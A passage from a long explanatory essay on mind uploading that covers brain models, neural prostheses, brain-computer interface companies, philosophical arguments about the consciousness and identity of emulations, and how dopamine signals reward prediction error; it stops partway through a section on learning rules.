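Unlike the fly modellers, a team led by Eric Wang built a model of mouse visual cortex in 2025 without using a wiring diagram. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the team had 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons in mice watching films. They trained an artificial neural network to predict each neuron's activity from the film, the animal's pupil position and its running speed.

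The team trained the network's large core on data from eight mice together. Smaller parts estimate what reached each mouse's retina, track its behaviour and convert the core's activity into predictions for its individual neurons. For a new mouse, the team kept the core fixed and trained only the smaller parts. This gave better predictions than a network trained from scratch on that mouse. The predictions were also accurate for films that the network hadn't seen, and the model neurons responded most strongly to the same edges and positions in the image as the real ones.

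In the terms used for emulation, this is an excellent simulation of a piece of brain. Nothing inside the core represents a particular synapse, so nobody could look there for a memory. Since one core works for many mice, most of what it contains must be common to them. That is very helpful for studying vision, but an upload needs what is particular to the individual.

The model could still help test an emulation of the same cortex built from a scan. Researchers could run both on thousands of new films and find the ones where their responses differed. They would then need to show those films to a real mouse to learn which one was wrong.

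### What a replacement part would have to do

Gradual replacement needs much more than recording. Suppose a surgeon wanted to exchange a single neuron for an artificial one. A typical human neuron has about 2,000 incoming synapses and makes about as many onto other cells. The replacement would have to:

1. detect the signals arriving at all 2,000 inputs, along with any neuromodulators nearby;
2. work out within about a millisecond whether the original would have fired;
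3. produce the right effect at each of the 2,000 outputs, excitatory or inhibitory and of the right strength;
4. go on learning as the original would have, while its living neighbours learn from it.

The surgeon would then have to repeat this 86 billion times. At one neuron a second, that would take about 2,700 years. Finishing within a decade would mean replacing roughly 270 neurons a second.

Gradual replacement would require the most connections between living and artificial parts at the halfway point. If half the neurons, chosen at random, were artificial, about 85 trillion synapses, half the brain's total, would join a living cell to an artificial one, and each would need its own sensor or stimulator. Replacing whole regions would require far fewer connections. The corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain, has only about 200 million fibres. But each step would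 then replace millions or billions of neurons at once, making the process less gradual.

(Whether a person would survive the process is a separate question, and a perfect set of parts wouldn't settle it.)

One advantage of replacement is that engineers could test it along the way. They could connect an artificial part's inputs but not its outputs, and let it run beside the living tissue for a month. If its outputs matched the tissue's, they could switch over, and if the patient then felt odd, they could switch back. One research group has done the first half of this for a few neurons at a time.

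### The hippocampal memory prosthesis

People need the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each side of the brain, to form new memories of events. Within it, signals pass from an area called CA3 to one called CA1. Theodore Berger, Dong Song, Robert Hampson and their colleagues have spent more than a decade building a device to imitate this step. Electrodes record from CA3, a model calculates how CA1 should respond, and other electrodes stimulate CA1 accordingly.

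For each CA1 neuron, the model adds up three things:

w(t) = u(t) + a(t) + ε(t)

Here u is the effect of recent spikes from all the recorded CA3 neurons, a is the after-effect of the CA1 neuron's own last spikes, and ε is random noise. The model neuron fires if w reaches a threshold. The effect u includes interactions, so two spikes close together can have more or less than twice the effect of one. The model has no dendrites or channels, and the team fits everything to recordings, so this is another simulation. But the part it simulates is small enough that matching its outputs might be sufficient.

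The team first tried it in rats, using a task described in *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*. A rat presses whichever of two levers is offered, waits up to 30 seconds while poking its nose into a hole in the opposite wall, and then has to choose the other lever. According to *Memory Prosthesis*, a 2019 review, rats with a chemically damaged link from CA3 to CA1 chose correctly less than half the time, no better than guessing, but more than 90% of the time with the device.

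The human patients all had epilepsy and already had electrodes in their brains to locate where their seizures began. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* reports that the model accurately predicted CA1 spikes from CA3 activity in eight of them. In 2018, Hampson, Song and colleagues reported that stimulation based on each patient's own patterns improved memory for pictures by about 37% after a short delay and 35% after a longer one. The benefit depended on the pattern, since random stimulation of equal strength and frequency had much less effect.

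A later experiment, which tested a simpler method in 14 patients, gave more mixed results. Instead of calculating CA1's response moment by moment, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, worked out one fixed pattern for each category of picture, such as animals or tools, and played it back while the patient looked at a picture. Memory changed significantly in about 22% of the combinations of patient and category, with improvements outnumbering declines by only about two to one. Among patients with poor memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, about 38% of combinations changed, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one.

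These results are encouraging for people with failing memories, but they are limited evidence about replacement, because each patient still had a hippocampus and the stimulation assisted it. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, from the same laboratories, distinguishes this assistance from a true prosthesis, which would have to supply the hippocampus's output after the tissue no longer could. The rat experiment came closer to replacement, but it tested memory for only one bit of information, which of two levers the animal had pressed.

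The scale also differs greatly, since the electrodes record from a few dozen neurons at best and human CA1 has more than ten million. Such a small sample can work because the living circuits downstream need only a recognisable hint of the right pattern and supply the rest. As more of the brain became artificial, there would be less living tissue to do this.

The device helps the brain store memories in its own synapses but does not store any itself. A replacement hippocampus for someone halfway through their life would have to contain the right information from the start, and extracting that information from living tissue involves all the difficulties of recording.

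### Moving into an extension

To get round this problem, Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola proposed an "exocortex" in *Coalescing Minds* (2012), an artificial piece of cortex connected to the living brain. Nobody would have to copy anything into it, because the brain would learn to use it, as it learns to use any new tissue or sense, and would gradually spread its work across both. As the living neurons died of old age, the exocortex would take over more of the work until it did all of it.

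For the proposal to work, the whole cortex must process information in much the same way, so that a general-purpose artificial cortex would fit anywhere. Scientists must also understand that processing well enough to reproduce it, and the cortex must be able to move its functions from one area to another.

There is some evidence for all of this except the second. People who go blind early often use their visual cortex to read Braille. Memories that at first depend on the hippocampus seem to rely increasingly on the cortex over months and years, so the brain has at least one way of moving them.

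But the brain doesn't move everything. The patient known as H.M. lost most of the hippocampus on both sides in an operation in 1953, and lived for another 55 years with almost no ability to form new memories of events. He had plenty of healthy cortex, but it never took over that function. A brain also has no obvious reason to move a memory that works where it is. If the neurons holding that memory then die, it is lost, however much room there is nearby. An extension might be able to prompt the transfer, perhaps by replaying old memories until it had learned them, but someone would have to invent that mechanism.

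The cerebellum, with most of the brain's neurons, isn't cortex in this sense and would need an extension of its own.

### Ten bits a second

A different objection concerns speed. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister collected measurements of how fast people act on information, and found about 10 bits a second for almost everything. For example, a very fast typist hits ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which makes 10 bits a second. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the measure counts only what affects the outcome, so hitting a key harder adds nothing because it doesn't change the text.

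An implant probably won't let people think at the speed of a computer. Neuralink's patients have controlled a cursor at up to 8 bits a second, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so about a thousand electrodes already bring someone close to the usual human rate. More electrodes might make the control more reliable, or restore speech and movement, but they probably won't make a healthy person's decisions much quicker.

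The low rate of human output is also a problem for reconstructing a person from a record of what they did. At 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day, a person produces about 2 gigabytes in 80 years. The estimate for holding a human emulation in memory was 3 to 5 petabytes, more than a million times as much.

The objection doesn't refute Sotala and Valpola, however, because the 10 bits describe a whole person's output, and far more information passes between parts of the brain. The limit would apply to an exocortex that a person consulted like a phone. But if the exocortex were connected the way the two halves of the brain are connected to each other, the limit would apply only to the combined person's behaviour.

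The main constraint is then the width of the connection. Suppose each channel carries 200 bits a second, a generous estimate. Sending 3 petabytes would take about 3,800 years through 1,000 channels, and about a week through 200 million, the number of fibres in the corpus callosum. Real signals are highly redundant and learning is slow, so the true times would be much longer, but the comparison shows roughly how far present implants are from an extension of this kind. The connection would also have to carry signals in both directions, and one that could write freely to a brain could also reach its pleasure circuits.

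### Implants in people

Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes the best-known implant, the N1. It has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot sews into the part of the brain that controls movement, and it transmits its recordings wirelessly. By the 2025 report, three paralysed people had used it for more than 4,900 hours in total, recently averaging 6.5 hours a day. In one patient, some of the threads pulled out of the brain after surgery, and the company had to change its software to compensate.

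Seven more people received Neuralink's implant in London between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. By early 2026 the total had reached 21, The Debrief reported. Musk has promised "high-volume" production, which the head of a rival company took to mean hundreds of implants a year, rising to the low thousands. Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025) noted that Neuralink led the field in money and attention but had implanted devices in far fewer people than older firms had.

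Other companies have made different compromises:

- Synchron threads a device with 16 electrodes through a vein, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. In 2024 it reported that none of the six patients in its American trial had died or suffered lasting disability because of the device within a year.
- Paradromics makes an implant with 421 electrodes. Surgeons placed one briefly in a patient during epilepsy surgery in 2025, and later that year American regulators allowed a trial for people who have lost their speech.
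- Science Corporation's PRIMA puts signals in. It is a chip of 378 light-sensitive pixels that sits under the retina. In a trial published in 2025, 26 of the 32 patients assessed after a year could see meaningfully better.
- Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, announced itself in January 2026 with about $250 million. It hopes to use ultrasound and engineered molecules instead of electrodes in the brain. What it announced was a research programme, with no device ready for patients.

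The most impressive results so far are in speech. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with motor neurone disease could talk through a computer with about 97% of the words correct. The software used signals from 256 electrodes in the brain area that controls the speech muscles to identify the sounds he was trying to make. It had no access to what he knew or remembered.

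Neuralink's N1 implant records from about a thousand places in the cortex that controls movement. Even a flawless version with a hundred times as many electrodes would miss nearly all of the brain, and none of the company's trials has tried to record a memory. Some founders still talk about these devices as if they led naturally to uploading. At a Neuralink demonstration in 2020, Musk said that people would eventually be able to save and replay their memories, and perhaps download them into a new body or a robot.

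Altman's own plans for uploading didn't depend on an interface. In 2018 he told *MIT Technology Review* that he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud, and that he had paid $10,000 to join a waiting list. The list was run by Nectome, a company that planned to preserve brains with the chemical fixative glutaraldehyde.

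## Whether the emulation would be conscious, and the same person

Suppose a company preserves a man's brain, and decades later someone scans it and builds an emulation that jokes, argues and remembers as he did. He might still have gained nothing, because the emulation might have no experiences, or it might be conscious but be somebody else with his memories. Whether it is conscious and whether it is him are separate questions, since an identical twin is conscious but is a different person.

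Here, a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. No instrument detects this directly, so people infer it in one another from their behaviour and the similarity of their brains. A good emulation would be designed to behave like a person, but its hardware would be physically very different from a brain.

### Fading and dancing qualia

The best-known argument that an emulation would be conscious comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) He starts by supposing the opposite. Imagine a robot whose silicon chips have the same causal organisation as Chalmers's neurons, so that it behaves exactly as he does, but which experiences nothing. He then imagines turning himself into the robot:

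1. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
2. The surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron, then another, until none are left. Each chip does the same job as the neuron it replaced, so behaviour never changes.
3. Experience is vivid at the start and, by assumption, absent at the end. Somewhere in between it must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanishes suddenly, a single neuron makes the difference between a full experience and none. Swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth would switch the experience on and off. Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with a jump like this.
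5. If it fades, there is a halfway person, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game Joe sees pale pink where Chalmers would see bright red, and hears a distant rumble instead of a roaring crowd. Yet Joe describes the game as bright and loud, and believes what he says, because his brain processes everything just as Chalmers's would. He is rational, attentive and wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.
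6. Both outcomes are very implausible. So experience probably stays the same throughout, and the robot is conscious after all.

If this works, it also covers scan-and-copy. The conclusion is about any system with the right organisation, however its makers arrived at it.

A second argument concerns what the experiences are like. Suppose the robot is conscious but sees blue where Chalmers sees red. Then somewhere along the series there are two systems that differ in only a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences, because nobody can get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps. A surgeon could install the silicon version of that tenth in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch. Each time someone flipped the switch, the apple on his desk would turn from red to blue or back again, and he would notice nothing, since his brain's organisation would be the same either way.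 Chalmers calls these dancing qualia and finds them even harder to accept than fading ones. (He later changed his mind about which argument is stronger, according to Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, and now prefers fading qualia.)

The switch works only if both circuits run at the same speed. Chalmers admits that this leaves open whether a much faster or slower copy would have different experiences, though he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone mattered. The question is relevant to uploads because the human-sized model at Fudan ran far slower than a living brain.

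### Whether behaviour would stay the same

Both arguments assume that a chip can do everything a neuron does for its neighbours. Chalmers says his principle about systems with the same organisation would still be true if no chip could do this, but the principle would then not help anyone who wants to upload.

In Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth raises the concern that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to simulate metabolism too. A replacement part in a living brain would have to affect the real chemistry around it. Emulation is easier in this respect because it can calculate the chemistry along with everything else. How much chemistry an emulation needs depends on scale separation, which is still an open question.

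Small errors in a chip shouldn't matter, because brains lose cells and change their chemistry every day without anyone becoming unconscious. Large errors would undermine the argument, but they would also tend to show up in behaviour, which would give people an ordinary reason to say that the emulation had failed.

### Losing experience without noticing

The philosopher John Searle imagined the replacement going differently. As chips replace more of your brain, you realise you are going blind. The doctors hold up something red and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you see nothing, but you hear your own voice calmly tell them there is a red object in front of you.

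Chalmers replies that your horror would have to happen somewhere in your brain. The remaining neurons do exactly what they would have done without the chips, and Searle doesn't think the chips have thoughts. So nothing in your head could be the thought "I can't see". This seems right, unless thoughts can occur independently of the brain. Anyone who believes that experience would fade should therefore accept that Joe doesn't notice.

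The philosopher Ned Block does accept something like this. Chalmers argues that Joe must judge his experience reliably because his mind works normally, meaning that his brain has the same organisation as Chalmers's. As Mogensen explains, Block objects that this assumes what Chalmers set out to prove. If silicon can't support experience, then Joe's ability to examine his experience is badly broken, however well the rest of him works. People with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients have impaired reasoning, whereas Joe's reasoning is fine.

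It is also unclear why anyone should trust Joe's reports about his experiences. A person who thinks the robot has no experiences already believes that a system can report vivid colours with perfect consistency and be wrong, and Joe's reports come from the same processes as the robot's. Chalmers would say that the robot is different because it has no conscious subject who could be mistaken, and that conscious beings are generally right about their own experiences. But the evidence for that generalisation comes only from beings whose brains were made entirely of living cells.

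Mogensen tries to avoid the conclusion that Joe is massively wrong about his own experience. If someone replaces the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time, at some point there is no fact about whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of anybody else. In the same way, if experience is a pattern of activity in a brain, there may be no fact about whether the half-silicon Joe has a brain, and so no fact about whether he has the original vivid experience. But he definitely doesn't have a fainter one. So nobody in the series is both definitely conscious and wrong about what their experience is like.

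This needs two controversial assumptions. The first is that consciousness can have borderline cases. The second is that experience belongs to the brain-wide pattern as a whole, so that no part of it would be conscious by itself. Without the second assumption, a surgeon could replace only the neurons that handle vision and produce someone who still heard and felt but had no visual experience, and didn't realise it. Chalmers accepts a view of this kind about the unity of experience, with some caveats. People who reject it often believe that small areas of the brain can produce experiences that a person can't report, which undermines Chalmers's confidence in people's judgement of their own experience.

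So someone can think that consciousness requires neurons without believing anything absurd. But Mogensen's reply gives no reason to think the view is true, and Chalmers's argument still makes it less attractive.

Chalmers also predicts that partial uploads would settle the matter in practice, because hardly anyone could see a friend with a half-silicon brain behaving as usual and think of them as a zombie. He is probably right about what people would believe. But the friend would behave the same way whether or not their conscious experience had gone, so their reassurance would not be evidence that it remained. Trying the procedure yourself would not help, because you too would report no change in either case.

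### Why the hardware might matter

Searle also objects that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, so there is no reason to think a simulated brain would feel anything. Chalmers answers that some properties, such as wetness, depend on what a thing is made of, while others depend only on how it is organised, so a simulated computer really is a computer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that you can play games on a simulated Atari. The software copy of the 6502 also ran *Donkey Kong*. The storm example illustrates Searle's view of consciousness but doesn't support it, and the examples of calculators and game consoles don't refute it, because the disagreement is over whether experience depends on material, as wetness does, or only on organisation, as arithmetic does.

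Integrated information theory gives a definite answer to whether an emulation would be conscious. Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who developed it, identifies consciousness with how much a physical system's parts influence one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. He measures this with a quantity called Φ, which is roughly the influence that would be lost if the system were cut where the cut does the least damage. If some cut would destroy no influence, Φ is zero.

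Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical hardware, not the program. In a brain, huge numbers of neurons act on each other in loops. In an ordinary processor, each transistor directly affects only a few others at any moment, so the machine divides into many tiny systems, each with almost no integrated information (Φ). A perfect emulation of your brain running on a data centre's chips would therefore have about as much experience as the same chips running any other program.

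Tononi's supporters and Chalmers can thus agree about every spike in an emulation and still disagree about whether it has experiences, because they differ over what it takes to have the same organisation as a brain. Chalmers accepts that one clerk could do the work of all the neurons in turn, recording each neuron's state on paper, and that the whole arrangement would have experiences (though the clerk wouldn't share them). For Tononi, a neuron on paper has no causal power of its own. Most people will side with him about the paper, but his theory has a strange consequence too. Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a big enough grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing interesting, would have a higher Φ than a human being. Tononi agreed, and accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

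Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues for biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He disputes the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness. In the standard theory of computation, a program is a sequence of steps and how long each step takes is irrelevant, but brains work in real time. They also have continuously varying electric fields and chemicals that drift between cells. An emulation can represent a field numerically, accurately enough to get every spike right, without the machine having such a field. If consciousness depends on the field itself, the emulation would not be conscious. Seth allows that life need not be based on carbon, and thinks conscious machines become more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

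The claim that an emulation would lack something consciousness requires can be tested by its behaviour only if the missing ingredient affects behaviour. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a kind of biological naturalism on which familiar computers can't reach some degree of sophistication that consciousness requires, perhaps because they lack a metabolism. A successful emulation could refute this view. On another view, the emulation would do everything the person did but still lack experience because of what it is made of, so no observation of its behaviour could count for or against the claim. Schwitzgebel finds neither view entirely compelling.

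Block's argument in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026) is of the latter kind. Block distinguishes the role a process plays from whatever physically carries it out, as an adding circuit could be made of transistors or water valves. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), he thinks many theories of consciousness neglect the possibility that consciousness depends on the biological machinery underneath the brain's computations. He argues that even if that machinery can be described as more computation, there is eventually a lower level that isn't computation.

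Observing animals can't settle whether Block is right, because every creature that people confidently regard as conscious has both the roles and the biology. He may be right, but his view would be more persuasive if someone could say which part of the biology produces experience, and why.

These views differ on neuromorphic hardware, which uses directly connected physical components that behave like neurons and synapses, instead of a processor that works through a list of numbers.

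| View | Emulation on an ordinary computer | Emulation on neuromorphic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Conscious, if the organisation is right | The same |
| Searle | Not conscious merely by running the program | Conscious only if the hardware has the brain's relevant causal powers |
| Integrated information theory | Almost no consciousness | Perhaps as much as a brain, if the physical connections match |
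| Seth | Very unlikely | More plausible, especially if the hardware is also lifelike |
| Block | Possibly not conscious | Depends on whether the components share the unknown biological property |

Johannes Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers could build some of them into a chip, most obviously continuous voltages and real-time operation.

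Neuromorphic hardware is no worse than an ordinary computer on any of these views, and far better on some. A cautious person would therefore choose it if the emulation were equally accurate, but they would need to check the design. Many of today's neuromorphic chips save space by using one circuit for many model neurons in turn, which would lose most of the advantage under Tononi's theory.

### Three theories of identity and three scans

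Even if the emulation is conscious, being exactly like you isn't enough to make it you. Two new coins are the same in quality, but they are not the same in number, which would mean that there was only one coin. If someone proposed to shoot you and keep a perfect duplicate, you would still have every reason to object.

Chalmers divides the main theories of what is enough for someone to remain the same person into three groups. Psychological theories require the right kind of continuity in memories, intentions and character. Biological theories require the same living brain or body to continue. Under closest-continuer theories, you are whichever later being is most closely related to you, provided the relation is close enough.

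Suppose a clinic scans a man called Dave. The clinic might destroy his brain and start one emulation, leave him unharmed and start one, or destroy his brain and start two at the same time.

| Theory | Brain destroyed, one upload | Dave unharmed, one upload | Brain destroyed, two uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Dave is the upload | Both have a claim | Both have an equal claim |
| Biological | Dave is dead | Dave is the man who got up from the scanner | Dave is dead |
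| Closest continuer | Dave is the upload | Dave is the man who got up from the scanner | A tie, so on the usual version Dave is neither |

The psychological theory has a problem when there are two candidates for being Dave. If the man and the upload were both Dave, they would be the same person, yet they soon have different thoughts in different places. Defenders usually add that continuity must not branch. But this implies that a harmless scan ends Dave's existence, even though the man is still alive and his brain is untouched.

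The closest-continuer theory handles that case better, but it makes survival depend on events elsewhere. Dave survives if a technician starts one upload, but not if a colleague in the next building starts another, even though the first upload is unchanged. It is hard to believe that starting the second upload could kill him.

The biological theory gives clear answers to all three, but it has more difficulty with gradual replacement. Chalmers imagines a surgeon replacing 1% of Dave's brain every month for 100 months. If Dave is still Dave after each operation, then he is still Dave at the end, when he has no biological brain. A biological theorist has to say that one of the operations killed him, or that he died gradually, even though he behaved normally and felt fine throughout.

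### What matters if identity doesn't

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped this debate, thought it was a mistake to search for the one copy that is really the original person. People can survive the loss of half the brain. Suppose surgeons move one half of yours into a new body and discard the other. You would probably count that as surviving. Now suppose they move each half into its own body, and both people wake up with your memories. You can't be both, because they are two different people. But nothing has gone wrong for either of them, and Parfit asked how a double success could be as bad as death.

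He concluded that surviving as numerically the same person matters less than continuity. He thought you should care that someone in the future will have your memories, character and plans because you had them, and you can have that relation to two people at once. On this view, all three of Dave's scans give him most of what he wants from ordinary survival. Chalmers thinks something like this is the optimist's best reply, but notes that it leaves the awkward question of whether the upload has the same rights as the man who got up from the scanner.

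Michael Cerullo proposed changing the concept of identity rather than treating it as less important. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2015) describes his theory of branching identity, in which a mind can split into several descendants, all with an equal claim to be continuations of the original. Dave's survival then doesn't depend on what happens in the next building. But the descendants aren't interchangeable. If the clinic starts running the upload on Monday and kills the biological Dave on Friday, the man who dies has had four days of experience that the upload doesn't share. He would be right to protest, and the upload's survival would be little comfort to him.

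### Objections to surviving as a copy

Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, argues that none of this removes the difference between a mind exactly like yours and your mind. Optimists often compare a person to a book such as *Ulysses*, which survives the burning of one copy because other copies exist. Hauskeller replies that the comparison leaves out the reader. Two people reading the same page at the same moment may have the same thoughts, but they are still two people. Copying transfers information, and he doesn't think the self that has the experiences is information.

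Hauskeller also rejects the argument from gradual replacement. Water cooled one degree at a time from 20 °C stays liquid for many steps but eventually freezes, and a self might likewise survive many replacements and then abruptly end. This is possible, so surviving the early replacements doesn't prove that a self would survive them all. But we can observe water freezing, and physicists can explain why it freezes when it does. Hauskeller has no similar explanation of why a self would end at one replacement rather than another, and the person would show no sign that it had happened. His point about the body is easier to accept. People love each other partly for the way they smile or hold a cup, so an emulation with a poor body might feel like a much reduced version of the original.

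Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider raise the difficulty that if Dave goes from his brain to a computer in an instant, he jumps across the room without passing through the space in between. People otherwise travel along continuous paths.

Wiley and Koene answer that gradual replacement involves jumps as well. An artificial neuron can't occupy the same space as the living one, so the job moves by something like 10 to 100 micrometres each time. Over 86 billion neurons that adds up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres. If this is harmless, why would a few metres across an operating theatre be fatal? They then build a chain of cases between the two methods:

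1. Compare scan-and-copy with replacing every neuron in place at the same instant. Assume that the resulting artificial brains are identical down to the last atom. The only difference is how far the functions moved, and there is no sensible distance at which survival should turn into death.
2. Compare instant replacement with slow replacement. The only difference is speed. Doing it in 100 days means replacing 10,000 neurons a second, and doing it in one day means a million a second. Again, there is no sensible rate at which survival should stop.
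3. So gradual replacement and scan-and-copy must have the same result. Either both preserve the person or neither does.

Wiley and Koene admit that this doesn't show whether the person survives, but they favour the view that he does. They also reject the idea that identity might blend from one person into another as the distance or speed increases, because two physically identical brains would then contain different proportions of Dave.

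The argument works against anyone who objects only to distance, but it is weaker against objections about speed. During slow replacement, living and artificial neurons keep exchanging signals, and the living ones adjust to their new neighbours. If the whole change takes less than about a millisecond, they hardly have time to exchange any. This difference gives a natural, if blurry, place for a cutoff between the two methods. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is along these lines: the intermediate stages might be what carries a person from one system to the next. Wiley and Koene would point out that the finished brain is the same in either case. But a molecule-for-molecule twin also has the same brain and isn't you, so how something came about can matter to what it is.

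Chalmers is fairly confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking they would also survive a destructive scan, but would hesitate before having one. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive a teleporter that rebuilt you from new matter, and 31% thought you would die. Among those with a psychological theory of identity, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% of those with a biological theory. The 2020 edition of the survey included a question about uploading itself, and about 54% chose death and 27% survival. Some of those who chose death may have doubted that the upload would be conscious, rather than that it would be the same person.

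These doubts should weigh differently on different people. Someone healthy who has a destructive scan risks decades of ordinary life. Someone who is about to die anyway has much less to lose, because the pessimist's outcome, in which they die and a copy lives on, is at least no worse for them than dying without one. (It could still be bad for the copy, depending on who controls it.)

### Reward without experience

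An emulation's reward signal would work whether or not the emulation felt pleasure, because the signal only has to change the strengths of simulated synapses. Ordinary learning programs adjust themselves in response to a number called reward, and few people think these programs feel pleasure.

An emulation that wasn't conscious could still wirehead. If it had write access to its reward signal, and each use strengthened the urge to use it again, it could neglect its work and friends just as a conscious emulation might. A faithful copy would also tell its friends that it felt wonderful, even though it felt no pleasure. The person it was copied from would then have given up a human life for a machine that kept triggering its own reward signal without feeling anything.

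If the upload is conscious, who has reason to worry about wireheading depends partly on the theory of identity. On the biological theory, Dave died in the scanner, and the upload that wireheads is someone else. If Parfit is right, Dave should care beforehand about the upload wireheading much as he would care about becoming an addict himself. The upload might enjoy wireheading, although even in a living brain a strong reward signal doesn't guarantee much pleasure.

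## Reward, pleasure and desire in the brain

When programmers build an AI that learns a game by trial and error, they write a reward function, which may be a single line of code that returns the score. An emulation would have no such line. Its code would describe how neurons and synapses work in general, and whatever gives a person their particular likes, such as a love of olives or of arguing, would be spread through the copied wiring.

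Suppose an upload called Anna is hungry and eats a bowl of soup. Her "reward" could mean any of these:

- the event, which is soup reaching her simulated mouth and stomach
- the circuit that evaluates the event, and responds more strongly when she is hungry
- the reward signal that this circuit produces, which strengthens whatever she did just before
- the value she has learned to attach to acts such as walking to the soup shop
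- the pleasure she feels

Strictly speaking, her reward function is the evaluating circuit. In everyday life all five tend to rise and fall together, so people rarely need to tell them apart. But experiments can separate most of them, and an upload with write access, meaning it can change the variables in its own emulation, could alter one without changing the others.

### Dopamine and surprise

The best-studied candidate for the reward signal is the firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, described recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first, most of the neurons (55% to 80%) fired a short burst when the monkey received a drop of fruit juice. The monkey then learned to touch a lever for juice when a small light came on. After several days of training, these neurons fired when the light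 appeared and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its usual rate exactly when the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

The neurons therefore weren't simply detecting juice. Their firing matched the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Computer scientists already had a learning method, called temporal difference learning, that used this quantity:

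δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

Here δ is the error, r(t) is the reward at time t, and V(t) is all the reward the animal expects from then on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the juice is worth 1 and γ is also 1, to keep things simple, the equation gives the pattern in the recordings:

| Moment | r(t) | V(t + 1) | V(t) | Error δ(t) | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
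| Juice arrives without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Light comes on, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Juice arrives as expected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| Expected juice doesn't arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dip |

These recordings show only that dopamine activity accompanies learning. Evidence that it causes learning came from experiments on blocking. If a rat already knows that a light means food, and a sound then starts to accompany the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound because it already expects the food. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a blocking experiment in which Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues made rats learn about the redundant cue by artificially activating their dopamine neurons. In other experiments, silencing the neurons had the same effect as a reward that was worse than expected.

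A burst of dopamine can teach an animal something even if no reward caused it. Dopamine neurons also respond in much the same way to a piece of apple as to juice, so the rest of the brain couldn't easily identify the cause from the burst alone.

### What else dopamine may carry

Dudhabhate and Costa think the resemblance between dopamine activity and prediction errors is probably among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they expect researchers either to heavily revise the theory that dopamine signals these errors or to give it up. Dopamine neurons that connect to different parts of the brain behave differently, and many don't seem to signal prediction errors at all. Activity matches prediction errors best in the neurons that reach the nucleus accumbens, a small area deep in the front of the brain that is important for motivation.

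Some results that conflict with the prediction-error theory of dopamine may only require adjusting it. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens climbed steadily as animals approached a reward they fully expected, when the prediction error should have been zero. Some neuroscientists took this as a sign that dopamine carries motivation. Others showed that the standard equations also produce a ramp if value rises steeply enough near the goal. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) narrowed the possible explanations by finding ramps in mice only when the gaps between trials were short compared with the trials themselves. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025), mice chose between two options whose payoffs switched without warning. The theory fitted their dopamine release better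 when the researchers assumed that each mouse was tracking the probability that a switch had happened.

Other results are harder to explain. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue predicted another, with no reward involved. The release tracked errors in those predictions too. If animals use dopamine to learn what leads to what, as well as what is worth having, an upload that flooded itself with the signal might damage its understanding of the world along with its priorities, though nobody has tested this.

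### One press against many meals

A simpler learning rule is enough to show why a reward signal under one's own control could be dangerous. It is a version of the Rescorla-Wagner model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s:

V ← V + α(r − V)

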